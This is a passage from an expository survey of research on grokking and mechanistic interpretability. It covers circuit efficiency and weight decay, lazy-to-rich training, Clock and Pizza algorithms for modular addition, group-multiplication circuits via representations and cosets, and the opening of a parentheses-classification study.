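The standard task is addition modulo 113 on whole numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, few enough to test a network on every pair left out of training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer on 30% of the pairs, or about 3,800. The transformer had one attention layer with four heads, followed by one MLP layer with 512 neurons. They trained it using weight decay and AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch.

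Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. The same thing happened from five random starting points. With enough training data, the delay disappeared and the training and test losses fell together.

The network changed more gradually than its test loss did. The final network adds numbers with a trigonometric algorithm that uses waves of only five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed those frequencies from the network's output at different points in training and measured how much the training loss rose. For the first 1,400 epochs the network was memorising and did not use these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, although the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorised. The sum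 of the squared weights fell smoothly in the middle period and sharply in the last one.

### Why weight decay favours an efficient circuit

For much of training, then, the network contains both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and its output is a mixture of theirs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes how weight decay can shift the mixture.

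The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The training loss is low when the right answer has a high probability. Once the right answer has the highest logit on every training example, multiplying all the logits by a number greater than 1 lowers the loss further, because it raises the right answer's probability. Larger logits generally require larger weights, which weight decay penalises, so training settles where the two effects balance.

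Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm. Shifting some of the output from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one leaves the training loss unchanged and reduces the weight penalty. Gradient descent can do this in small steps because the network sums the circuits' logits.

According to Varma and colleagues, grokking occurs when three conditions hold:

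- The network can form both a memorising and a generalising circuit that do well on the training data.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

If the memorising and generalising circuits were equally efficient, training would not move the network away from memorising. The delay occurs because the generalising circuit is slower to learn; otherwise the network would generalise from the start.

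### A toy model with two lookup tables

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answers on the training inputs. On the test inputs, the generalising table gives the right answers and the memorising table gives confident wrong ones. The model multiplies the generalising table's output by a weight w_G and the memorising table's output by a weight w_M, then adds the results.

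Each table also has a number P, the parameter norm that a circuit would need to produce its output at a weight of 1. Scaling the output to a weight w costs a norm of

w^(1/κ) × P

This formula comes from ReLU networks without bias terms. With κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so scaling the output by w requires multiplying the weights by w^(1/κ). Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights, which in this model is the sum of the two circuits' squared norms.

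Take κ = 1, with P = 1 for the generalising circuit and P = 2 for the memorising one. For a total output of 1, training must minimise

w_G² + 4w_M², with w_G + w_M = 1

At the minimum, moving a little output from one circuit to the other no longer reduces the penalty, so the two slopes are equal and 2w_G = 8w_M. The generalising circuit therefore gets four times the weight of the memorising one, 0.8 against 0.2. The penalty is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, compared with 1 for the generalising circuit alone and 4 for the memorising circuit alone. Weight decay here gives more weight to the efficient circuit but does not eliminate the other.

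Varma and colleagues prove in an appendix that, for κ below 2, each circuit's weight is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). If κ is 2 or more, every circuit except the most efficient gets a weight of zero. With the same values of P, the split changes quickly as κ rises:

| κ | Generalising weight : memorising weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 : 1 |
| 1.2 | 8 : 1 |
| 1.5 | 64 : 1 |
| 2 or more | Memorising circuit dropped entirely |

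At κ = 2 the penalty is w_G + 4w_M, so each unit of output moved to the generalising circuit lowers the penalty by the same amount, and the penalty is lowest when that circuit produces all the output. Above 2, each further unit of output from a circuit adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit produces all the output. Below 2, the first small amount of output from any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty, so every circuit produces some of the output at the minimum. The proof assumes that the circuits give identical logits on the training data and that their norms are separate, but circuits in a real network may share weights.

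To control how fast each table's weight grows, the researchers wrote it as the product of two factors. Each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, so a pair that starts small grows slowly. They started the memorising pair at 0 and 1 and the generalising pair at 0 and 0.005, and set κ to 1.2. The memorising table dominated at first. The generalising table didn't grow noticeably until about step 2,500, but it then replaced the memorising table, and the test loss fell. When they raised the generalising table's P to 4, which made it less efficient than the memorising table, the test loss never fell. When both pairs started from the same values, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

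The simulation shows that the three conditions can produce grokking, but not why a real generalising circuit would be more efficient or slower to learn, because the researchers chose both properties.

### Memorising gets more expensive as the dataset grows

Varma and colleagues argue that memorising circuits become less efficient as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store something new for nearly every added example, so it needs a larger norm to keep its logits the same size. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer on the new example, so it does not have to change. Gate counts behave similarly, because a lookup table needs more gates for each answer it stores, while a circuit for addition modulo 113 stays the same size.

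Memorising should be more efficient than generalising when there are only a handful of examples, and less efficient when there are many. The two should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size in between, and grokking should happen only above that size. If the set of possible inputs is very small, even the full dataset may be smaller than the critical size.

To test the argument, the researchers trained networks that could use only one kind of circuit. To get memorising networks, they used random training labels, which follow no rule and so have to be memorised. To get generalising networks, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the output came from the trigonometric algorithm. They then varied the amount of data and the strength of weight decay. For logits of a given size, the norm rose with the number of examples in the memorising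 networks but not in the generalising ones.

The measurements also varied a lot with the random starting weights. Some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones, so the critical size varies between runs.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency determines which circuit a network uses, removing training data should reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below the critical size, memorising is the more efficient way to fit the subset, so the network should return to memorising. They call this ungrokking.

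Their runs used subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smaller ones, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. At around 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at a test accuracy of about 70%. The researchers had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect where the drop occurs, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. As predicted, the curves for different strengths almost coincided. They also found ungrokking on other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks, and for most of these the drop again did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

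Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new material, but in these experiments the network trained only on some of the examples it already handled correctly. This makes ungrokking strong evidence for the efficiency account.

Near the critical dataset size, a network might also end up with a balanced mixture of the two circuits and generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it, because training might instead leave only one circuit. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and the example they show in detail reached a test accuracy of 83%.

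Many other runs paused at a middling accuracy before generalising fully. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for 10 million more. Its parameter norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suspect that it had found a more efficient generalising circuit. They guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training, so a mixture may be the final state in fewer than six in 200 runs.

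The mixtures are hard to explain if κ in the toy model is literally the number of layers, because any network with at least two layers would then drop the less efficient circuit. In the ungrokking experiments, the balance between the circuits at the end of training instead shifted smoothly with dataset size, as the model predicts for κ below 2. The measure of each circuit's strength is rough, and the researchers say it tends to overstate that of the generalising circuit. Still, κ seems better treated as an adjustable parameter of the toy model than as a count of layers.

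The starting weights also mattered. One network trained from random weights reached 70% accuracy with about 2,000 pairs, more than twice as many as networks that had already generalised needed to keep that accuracy. Varma and colleagues found that networks starting from a generalising solution always ended with a lower training loss than those starting from random weights, so training from random weights had missed a better solution. The researchers conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

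### Compressing the network during training

Parameter norm is only one way to measure how much a network stores. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress the network itself. Compressing the raw weights reveals little, because most of the file is random noise left over from the starting weights and from training. They therefore simplified the network first:

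1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler approximation that keeps only its strongest patterns, where this saves space.
2. Round the resulting numbers to a coarse grid.
3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record its size.

A search over the settings in the first two steps finds the smallest file that passes the check. The size of this file is an upper bound on the network's description length, and it was 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression.

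They applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with their own regularisation method, the compressed size rose while the network memorised, peaked, and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without regularisation also grew more complex as they memorised, but they stayed that way and never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several tolerances. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that measures of complexity fall as networks generalise on modular arithmetic, and presents the link as a hypothesis about transformers rather than a proof about SGD.

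DeMoss and colleagues argue that complexity explains grokking better than the weight norm does. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, but a network can still store a lot of detail in the low-order digits of small weights. Musat's theorem on minimum norm rules this out by assuming weights of fixed precision. DeMoss and colleagues discouraged such storage during training by adding random noise to the weights, which destroys fine detail. They also penalised weight matrices with many independent patterns. Combined with weight decay, these methods gave more compressible networks than weight decay alone.

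The timing fits the idea that networks generalise by finding a simpler solution, but it does not show which change causes the other. The result also depends on good compression. When the researchers used rounding without the matrix approximation, they could no longer see the rise and fall in the networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. Compressed file size also does not measure gate count, because repeated blocks of weights compress well but still need separate gates.

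### What changes the length of the delay

Circuit efficiency helps explain which solution training reaches, but explains little about how long training takes to reach it. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) studied the delay in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* by changing where a one-layer transformer applies layer normalisation. The task was again addition modulo 113.

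Networks that normalised only the input to the MLP layer generalised fastest, followed by networks that normalised the inputs to both the MLP and attention layers. Networks that normalised only the attention inputs came third, slightly faster than those with no normalisation. All four versions eventually developed the same kind of wave-based structure in their weights.

Singh and colleagues trace much of the difference to the size of the signal entering the MLP layer. In the network without normalisation, they measured at each step how much the training loss changed when they removed the signal's size and kept only its direction. This raised the loss a lot while the network was memorising, but the increase shrank as the network generalised. They interpret the signal's size as a shortcut that lets the MLP layer fit the training data without learning the rule, and normalising the layer's input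 removes this shortcut.

Normalising only the values in the attention layer sped up generalisation, but normalising only the queries and keys stopped the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs. Higher learning rates and stronger weight decay both shortened the delay before generalisation.

The four main versions learned similar solutions at very different speeds, so the circuit complexity of addition modulo 113 cannot by itself predict when a network will learn it. If training stops early, two networks that would eventually learn the same solution can behave quite differently on new inputs.

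### The move from lazy to rich learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking without reference to efficiency. A network's features are the internal signals it combines to produce an output. In "lazy" training, the network hardly changes the features its random starting weights provide, and fits the data by recombining them. In "rich" training, it changes the features themselves. On this account, a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily, with features poorly suited to the task, and later learns better ones.

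Their main example is a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function of D input numbers. Its starting features mostly capture linear relationships. If those features stayed fixed, the network would need on the order of D² examples to generalise, but a network that learns new features can generalise from far fewer. With a number of examples between those sizes, the network can fit the data lazily at first and generalise later. In one set of runs, a network trained on 50 examples never generalised, one trained on 120 grokked, and one trained on 500 generalised without delay.

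The researchers also controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change and the delay is long. When α is small, the network has to change its features early and the delay disappears. Making the starting features less suited to the target also lengthened the delay.

Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the parameter norm rose during training. The norm also rose when a two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs. They take this as evidence against Varma's account, since the generalising solution had a larger norm than the earlier memorising solution. They similarly reinterpret *Omnigrok* (2022), which induced grokking on tasks such as image classification by starting with large weights. *Omnigrok* explained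 the grokking by a mismatch between the training and test losses at large norms, but large starting weights also make training lazier.

The case for this account is weaker in transformers. Kumar and colleagues lengthened and shortened the delay in the transformer from Nanda's experiments by changing α. But they also found that this network soon departed from lazy behaviour and still grokked. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

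Singh and colleagues found a problem with using α as a control. Kumar's method divides the learning rate by α² to keep step sizes comparable, which works for plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss. But AdamW already adjusts its step sizes, so the division changes the actual learning rate and the strength of weight decay. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the effect reversed, and networks with a larger α generalised sooner. They also found that the features changed throughout training.

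### Grokking without weight decay

Kumar's networks grokked without weight decay, and *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) reports the same for a network whose starting weights were eight times the usual size. But the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, and neither did those of DeMoss and colleagues. These experiments differ in architecture, loss function and starting weights, so the results need not contradict each other.

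Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. With a loss that always rewards greater confidence, gradient descent may tend to increase the gap between right and wrong answers relative to the size of the weights. If this adds to the effect of weight decay, networks without weight decay should still grok, only more slowly. Reports that the delay grows as weight decay weakens fit this suggestion, but Varma and colleagues did not test it directly.

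The rising norm in Kumar's experiments is harder to dismiss. It shows that delayed generalisation does not require the total norm to fall. A defender of efficiency could reply that the total norm includes leftover starting weights that belong to neither circuit, and that without weight decay nothing removes them. A fair test would compare the norms that the two circuits need to produce the same output.

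The two accounts are largely compatible. Kumar and colleagues agree that weight decay helps, and suggest that it does so by forcing the features to change. When they raised weight decay fivefold in the transformer, the delay vanished, but it returned when they then increased α. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the ideas mathematically. In its account, training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then slowly reduces the norm until it reaches the rich one. The paper also says that, to its authors' knowledge, grokking cannot occur without weight decay when a network predicts numbers rather than categories. Kumar's quadratic example seems to be a counterexample.

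Ungrokking is the clearest reason to keep efficiency in the explanation. The lazy-to-rich account describes how a network leaves the features it started with, but it does not obviously explain why a network that has already learned good features would abandon them when someone removes training examples. The efficiency account predicted before the experiment that this would happen and that it would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

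### When both circuits generalise

Dataset size helps explain why a network generalises instead of memorising, because only memorising needs a larger weight norm as the data grows. It does not help to choose between two generalising circuits. In the three-bit example, copying and parity both give the right answer whenever b and c are equal. Neither rule would have to store anything new to fit more examples of that kind, for instance on longer inputs, so there is no critical dataset size at which one becomes more efficient than the other.

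The theorem behind the toy model still applies, since it covers any number of circuits that agree on the training data, whether or not they generalise. But using it requires the norm P of each circuit. For copying and parity, that means working out how large the weights must be for a particular architecture to compute each rule. A gate count can replace this calculation only if circuits with fewer gates also need smaller weights in that architecture.

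The preference may also be slight. If one generalising circuit has P = 1 and another has P = 1.1, the model splits the output between them 1.21 to 1 when κ = 1, but assigns all of it to the first circuit when κ is 2 or more. Where the two rules disagree, the network would follow the first circuit in both cases. With κ = 1, however, it would do so with little confidence, and a small difference in how fast the circuits develop could reverse the result in a training run of limited length.

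Varma and colleagues' measurements suggest that efficiency can vary even among networks that learn the same algorithm. Networks that had all learned the trigonometric method needed different parameter norms to produce logits of the same size. The researchers think this may be because each network used its own set of wave frequencies, some more efficient than others, and because the random starting weights determined which set gradient descent found.

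## Several exact algorithms for modular addition and group multiplication

Networks that have grokked addition modulo 113 all compute the same function, which has a single circuit complexity, but they can use different algorithms, and their learned circuits can differ in size. Modular arithmetic therefore allows a narrower test of whether training produces the smallest of several learned circuits that give perfect answers.

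The smallest Boolean circuit for modular addition doesn't help much in predicting what a network will learn. A binary adder, followed by a step that subtracts 113 when the sum is 113 or more, needs only about a hundred gates. But these networks receive each number as a separate token instead of as binary digits, with nothing to show that 57 comes after 56, and they learn something quite unlike a binary adder.

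### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer turns numbers into angles and adds them by rotation, as a clock face does. With modulus 12, each number stands for a multiple of 30°. The network would compute 10 + 5 as follows:

1. The embedding, a table of learned values for each token, supplies the cosine and sine of each angle. For 10, at 300°, these are 0.5 and −0.87. For 5, at 150°, they are −0.87 and 0.5.
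2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The results are 0 and 1, which is the point at 90°.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between 90° and the angle for c. The score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for 2 and 4, and lower for the rest.

The second step is the difficult one for a network because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, while the third only multiplies by fixed weights.

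The right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next best here. A network can widen the gap by repeating the calculation at another frequency. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k × 30° apart on the circle, so frequency 5 puts them 150° apart. The table shows the scores by how far c is from the right answer.

| Distance from right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
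| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With modulus 113, a cosine of a single frequency would be only about 0.0015 higher for the correct answer than for the next-highest answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with that sum lowered the test loss.

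### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some of them avoid the multiplication used in the rotation method. The paper calls the rotation method Clock and the alternative Pizza.

Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two points. In the modulus 12 example, the midpoint between 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), at an angle of 225°. The midpoint between 1 and 2 is at 45°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that sums to 3 has its midpoint on that line, and doubling either angle gives 90°, the angle for 3. The lines for the different answers divide the circle into slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

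The network can double an angle without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The drawback is that midpoints differ in length. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is 0.97 from the centre, that of 10 and 5 only 0.26. Opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre itself, which has no direction at all. If w is the angle per unit at a given frequency, the scores are:

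- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but Pizza still gives weak scores to nearly opposite ones. Using several frequencies helps, because a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency usually isn't at another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. The network also had three extra circles that gave strong scores to the pairs its three main circles handled badly. By the end of training, the extra circles hardly mattered, since the main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy. The researchers conjecture that the extra circles formed early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later removed them from the prediction.

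Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Distance irrelevance is low when the score for the right answer depends on a − b, as it does in Pizza. It was 0.17 in the typical Pizza network and 0.85 in the typical Clock network. The second measurement compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. These responses were 99% similar in Pizza, which averages the inputs and so treats them alike, and 33% similar in Clock, where the response to one input depends on the other.

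The typical Clock network was a standard transformer, while the typical Pizza network had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Zhong and colleagues varied the "attention rate" from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (normal attention). One-layer transformers of width 128 learned Pizza at low rates and Clock at high rates, with a clear transition between them. The researchers also varied the width from 32 to 512 and found that the transition came at higher attention rates in wider networks, so widening a network at a fixed rate could change the algorithm it learned from Clock to Pizza. Some networks near the transition may use Clock at some frequencies and Pizza at others.

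Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 12% or less of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other algorithms, whose embeddings form lines or more complicated curves, for later study.

### Which of the two is smaller?

Clock needs four products per frequency. Zhong and colleagues' simplest version of Pizza needs four absolute values per frequency, or eight ReLU neurons, though trained networks use something more complicated. If a product and an absolute value each count as one step, the two algorithms are the same size at a single frequency, and Clock is probably smaller overall because it doesn't need extra frequencies to cover weak pairs. If the network has to build its products from ReLU neurons, Clock is larger. The size of a parity circuit likewise depends on whether XOR counts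 as a gate.

The effect of the attention rate fits a preference for small circuits, provided that the measure of size accounts for the architecture. Normal attention multiplies input-dependent weights by other input-dependent quantities, so a circuit can compute products with few extra components. Constant attention doesn't provide these products because its weights don't depend on the input.

The effect of width is harder to explain, because neither algorithm needs more steps in a wider network, so counting steps doesn't explain why the transition moves. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number. That might mean Pizza needs a smaller parameter norm in wide networks, but they did not measure the norm each algorithm needs. Size can therefore be reconciled with the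 switch after the fact, but nobody has used it to predict where the switch happens.

### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into several with small ones. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number in both sets.

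A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors that would divide the numbers into exact cosets, but a wave can group them approximately. A neuron that follows a wave is active for numbers near the wave's peaks, and McCracken and colleagues call this set of numbers an approximate coset. Neurons with different phases and frequencies pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the output layer finds the number that belongs to all of them. When the researchers relabelled the numbers so that every wave had frequency 1, first-layer neurons from Clock, Pizza and plain MLP networks looked alike. They checked this across networks of one to four layers and many training settings.

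They also calculated how many frequencies such a network needs. According to their theorem, a network with modulus 113 and four random frequencies has at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, six frequencies are enough. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

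This does not refute Zhong's measurements. Clock and Pizza still produce different scores from the same inputs. McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template, and compare it to a search method that a programmer can implement with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes Zhong's networks only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, and the template is too general to have a definite number of gates.

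### How many frequencies, and which ones

If networks learned the smallest circuit of this kind, they would use a single frequency, because one frequency is enough to give the right answer on every input and each additional one needs more neurons. But McCracken and colleagues say that networks rarely learn single-frequency solutions, which appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

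The maximum-margin account makes the opposite prediction. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the score for the right answer and the highest score for a wrong one. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) showed that among networks with the same parameter norm, one hidden layer and neurons that square their input, those with the largest margin use every available frequency (56 for modulus 113).

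In the modulus 12 example, frequency 1 alone gives a gap of 0.13. Splitting the weight equally between frequencies 1 and 5 raises the gap to 0.5 without raising the maximum score. The larger circuit can therefore be more efficient in Varma's sense, because it needs less total output to reach the same confidence.

Trained networks match each prediction only in part. McCracken and colleagues report that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies if each number has its own input neuron, as the maximum-margin account predicts. Networks with a trainable embedding or another layer learn only a handful of frequencies, and the researchers say they don't know why. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, suggest that splitting the input weights into an embedding and a second matrix may favour solutions with few independent patterns.

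Neither account predicts which frequencies a network will use when the modulus is prime. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other, so all frequencies have circuits of the same size. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice to the starting weights. In its simplified model, frequencies compete within each neuron from small random starting values. A frequency has an advantage if it starts with a larger amplitude, or if the phases of its input and output waves are nearly aligned at the start.

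### Multiplying permutations

The integers modulo n form a group under addition. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another example is S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five items. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order can affect the result.

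A representation assigns a square matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Rotation matrices do this for modular addition, with one representation for each frequency. An irreducible representation is one that cannot be split into smaller ones. Every finite group has a limited number of these, and their matrices can have different dimensions, so the possible solutions for group multiplication can differ in size.

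Chughtai and colleagues proposed a general version of the trigonometric algorithm. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab.

They trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds for each:

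- addition modulo 113 and modulo 118
- the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides
- the permutations of five items and of six items
- the even permutations of five items, those made from an even number of swaps

They also trained 50 MLPs on S5 alone. All the networks seemed to use the same algorithm, but the representations they used varied with the seed. The table shows the results for these runs, leaving out the trivial representation, which carries no information.

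| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Entries per matrix | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | Among the two most common |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | Among the two most common |
| Standard × sign | 4 | 16 | Less often |
| Two others | 5 | 25 | About as often as standard × sign |
| One other | 6 | 36 | Never |

The sign representation only records whether a permutation is even or odd, so it cannot solve the task alone, whereas a four-dimensional representation can. Chughtai and colleagues therefore expected networks to learn nothing above four dimensions and to choose arbitrarily between the two four-dimensional representations. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they preferred the standard representation to the other four-dimensional one. The number of representations each network learned also varied, but was most often two.

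Networks still tended to learn low-dimensional representations, since they never learned the largest one and consistently learned the smallest one first. But dimension cannot explain the preference between two representations of the same dimension. Parameter norm apparently can't either, because Chughtai and colleagues report that standard × sign performs better for a given norm. That comparison may be incomplete, since most networks also learned the sign representation, and the representation that works best alongside it may not be the one that works best alone.

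*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to the same question of whether a network trained on an arbitrary finite group learns the group's irreducible representations.

### The same networks described with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six items, and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the one-dimensional sign case.

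Their explanation uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups. For example, the 24 permutations that leave item 1 in place are a subgroup of S5. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that put item 1 in position 5.

Each neuron adds a value for the left permutation to a value for the right one. In one example, both values come from the list 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, depending on which coset the permutation belongs to. The learned values sum to zero if and only if the product puts a particular item in a particular position, so a nonzero sum rules out that placement. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, but a second neuron with the opposite signs can detect them. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of item and position hold identifies the product.

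Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5, or all 1,455 subgroups of S6, for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's activity. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the neurons that did not fit did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

They also tested the cancellation directly. Flipping the sign of one permutation's values reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both signs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each neuron a better detector, lowered the loss further, which the matrix account would not lead us to expect.

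Most of Chughtai's evidence fits both accounts. For example, the logits correlate with the diagonal sums of the matrices, but Stander and colleagues prove that counting the cosets shared by ab and c produces a similar correlation. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) found that simple classifiers can read membership of some subgroups from a network's internal signals, so the information is present, but the network may not use it.

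Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two accounts. The standard representation shuffles five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space just as the permutations shuffle five items. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, so the network does use the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. But the neuron only has to track where the permutations send its two vectors, which is the same information as coset membership, so it doesn't have to multiply two general matrices.

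To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. For S5, the program ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get useful guarantees from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence for the combined account in those networks, though the account may miss something in the other 55%.

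### One set of weights, several circuit sizes

These descriptions give different sizes for the part of an S5 network that uses the standard representation:

| Description | Size |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 4 × 4 matrices by the usual method | 64 products |
| Test 25 item-and-position combinations with two neurons each | 50 neurons |
| Use one neuron for each pair of Wu's vectors | 25 neurons |
| Count the neurons in Chughtai's main network | 119 neurons |

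The sign circuit has the same problem. Wu's version needs two neurons and an output bias. Chughtai and colleagues say theirs needs at least four neurons, and their main network used seven.

The number of distinct circuits can depend on whether a researcher classifies them by representation or by coset. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one particular subgroup matched one representation in some runs and another in others. A researcher would count these as two circuits when classifying by representation, but as one when classifying by coset. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes a network with only nine active neurons, trained on the permutations of four items with a method that encourages separate modules. The paper relates the same neurons both to representations and to subgroups or cosets.

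The disagreement matters for the hypothesis because a researcher who expects small circuits could choose whichever description makes the learned circuit look small. The number of active neurons and the parameter norm don't depend on that choice, because anyone can calculate them from the weights. But both measures include redundant neurons. Wu and colleagues often found several neurons computing what one could, which may be why Chughtai's network had 119 neurons when 25 would have been enough.

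## Counting or nesting parentheses: solutions compared by how tightly they constrain the weights

The networks that learned modular addition or group multiplication used different algorithms but agreed on every input. On a parentheses task, networks that fit the training data equally well disagree on new strings, as copying and parity do in the three-bit example. Researchers have trained hundreds of networks on this task and recorded which rule each learned. They have also used the task to test another measure of simplicity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights.

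### Two rules that agree on every training string

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training labels:

- **Equal-Count** accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nested** accepts a string only if the parentheses also pair up properly, as they do in a correctly written formula.

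The running height of a string, read from left to right, is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. Equal-Count requires the height to end at zero. Nested also requires that it never fall below zero.

| String | Height after each symbol | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind found in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | Yes |
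| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |
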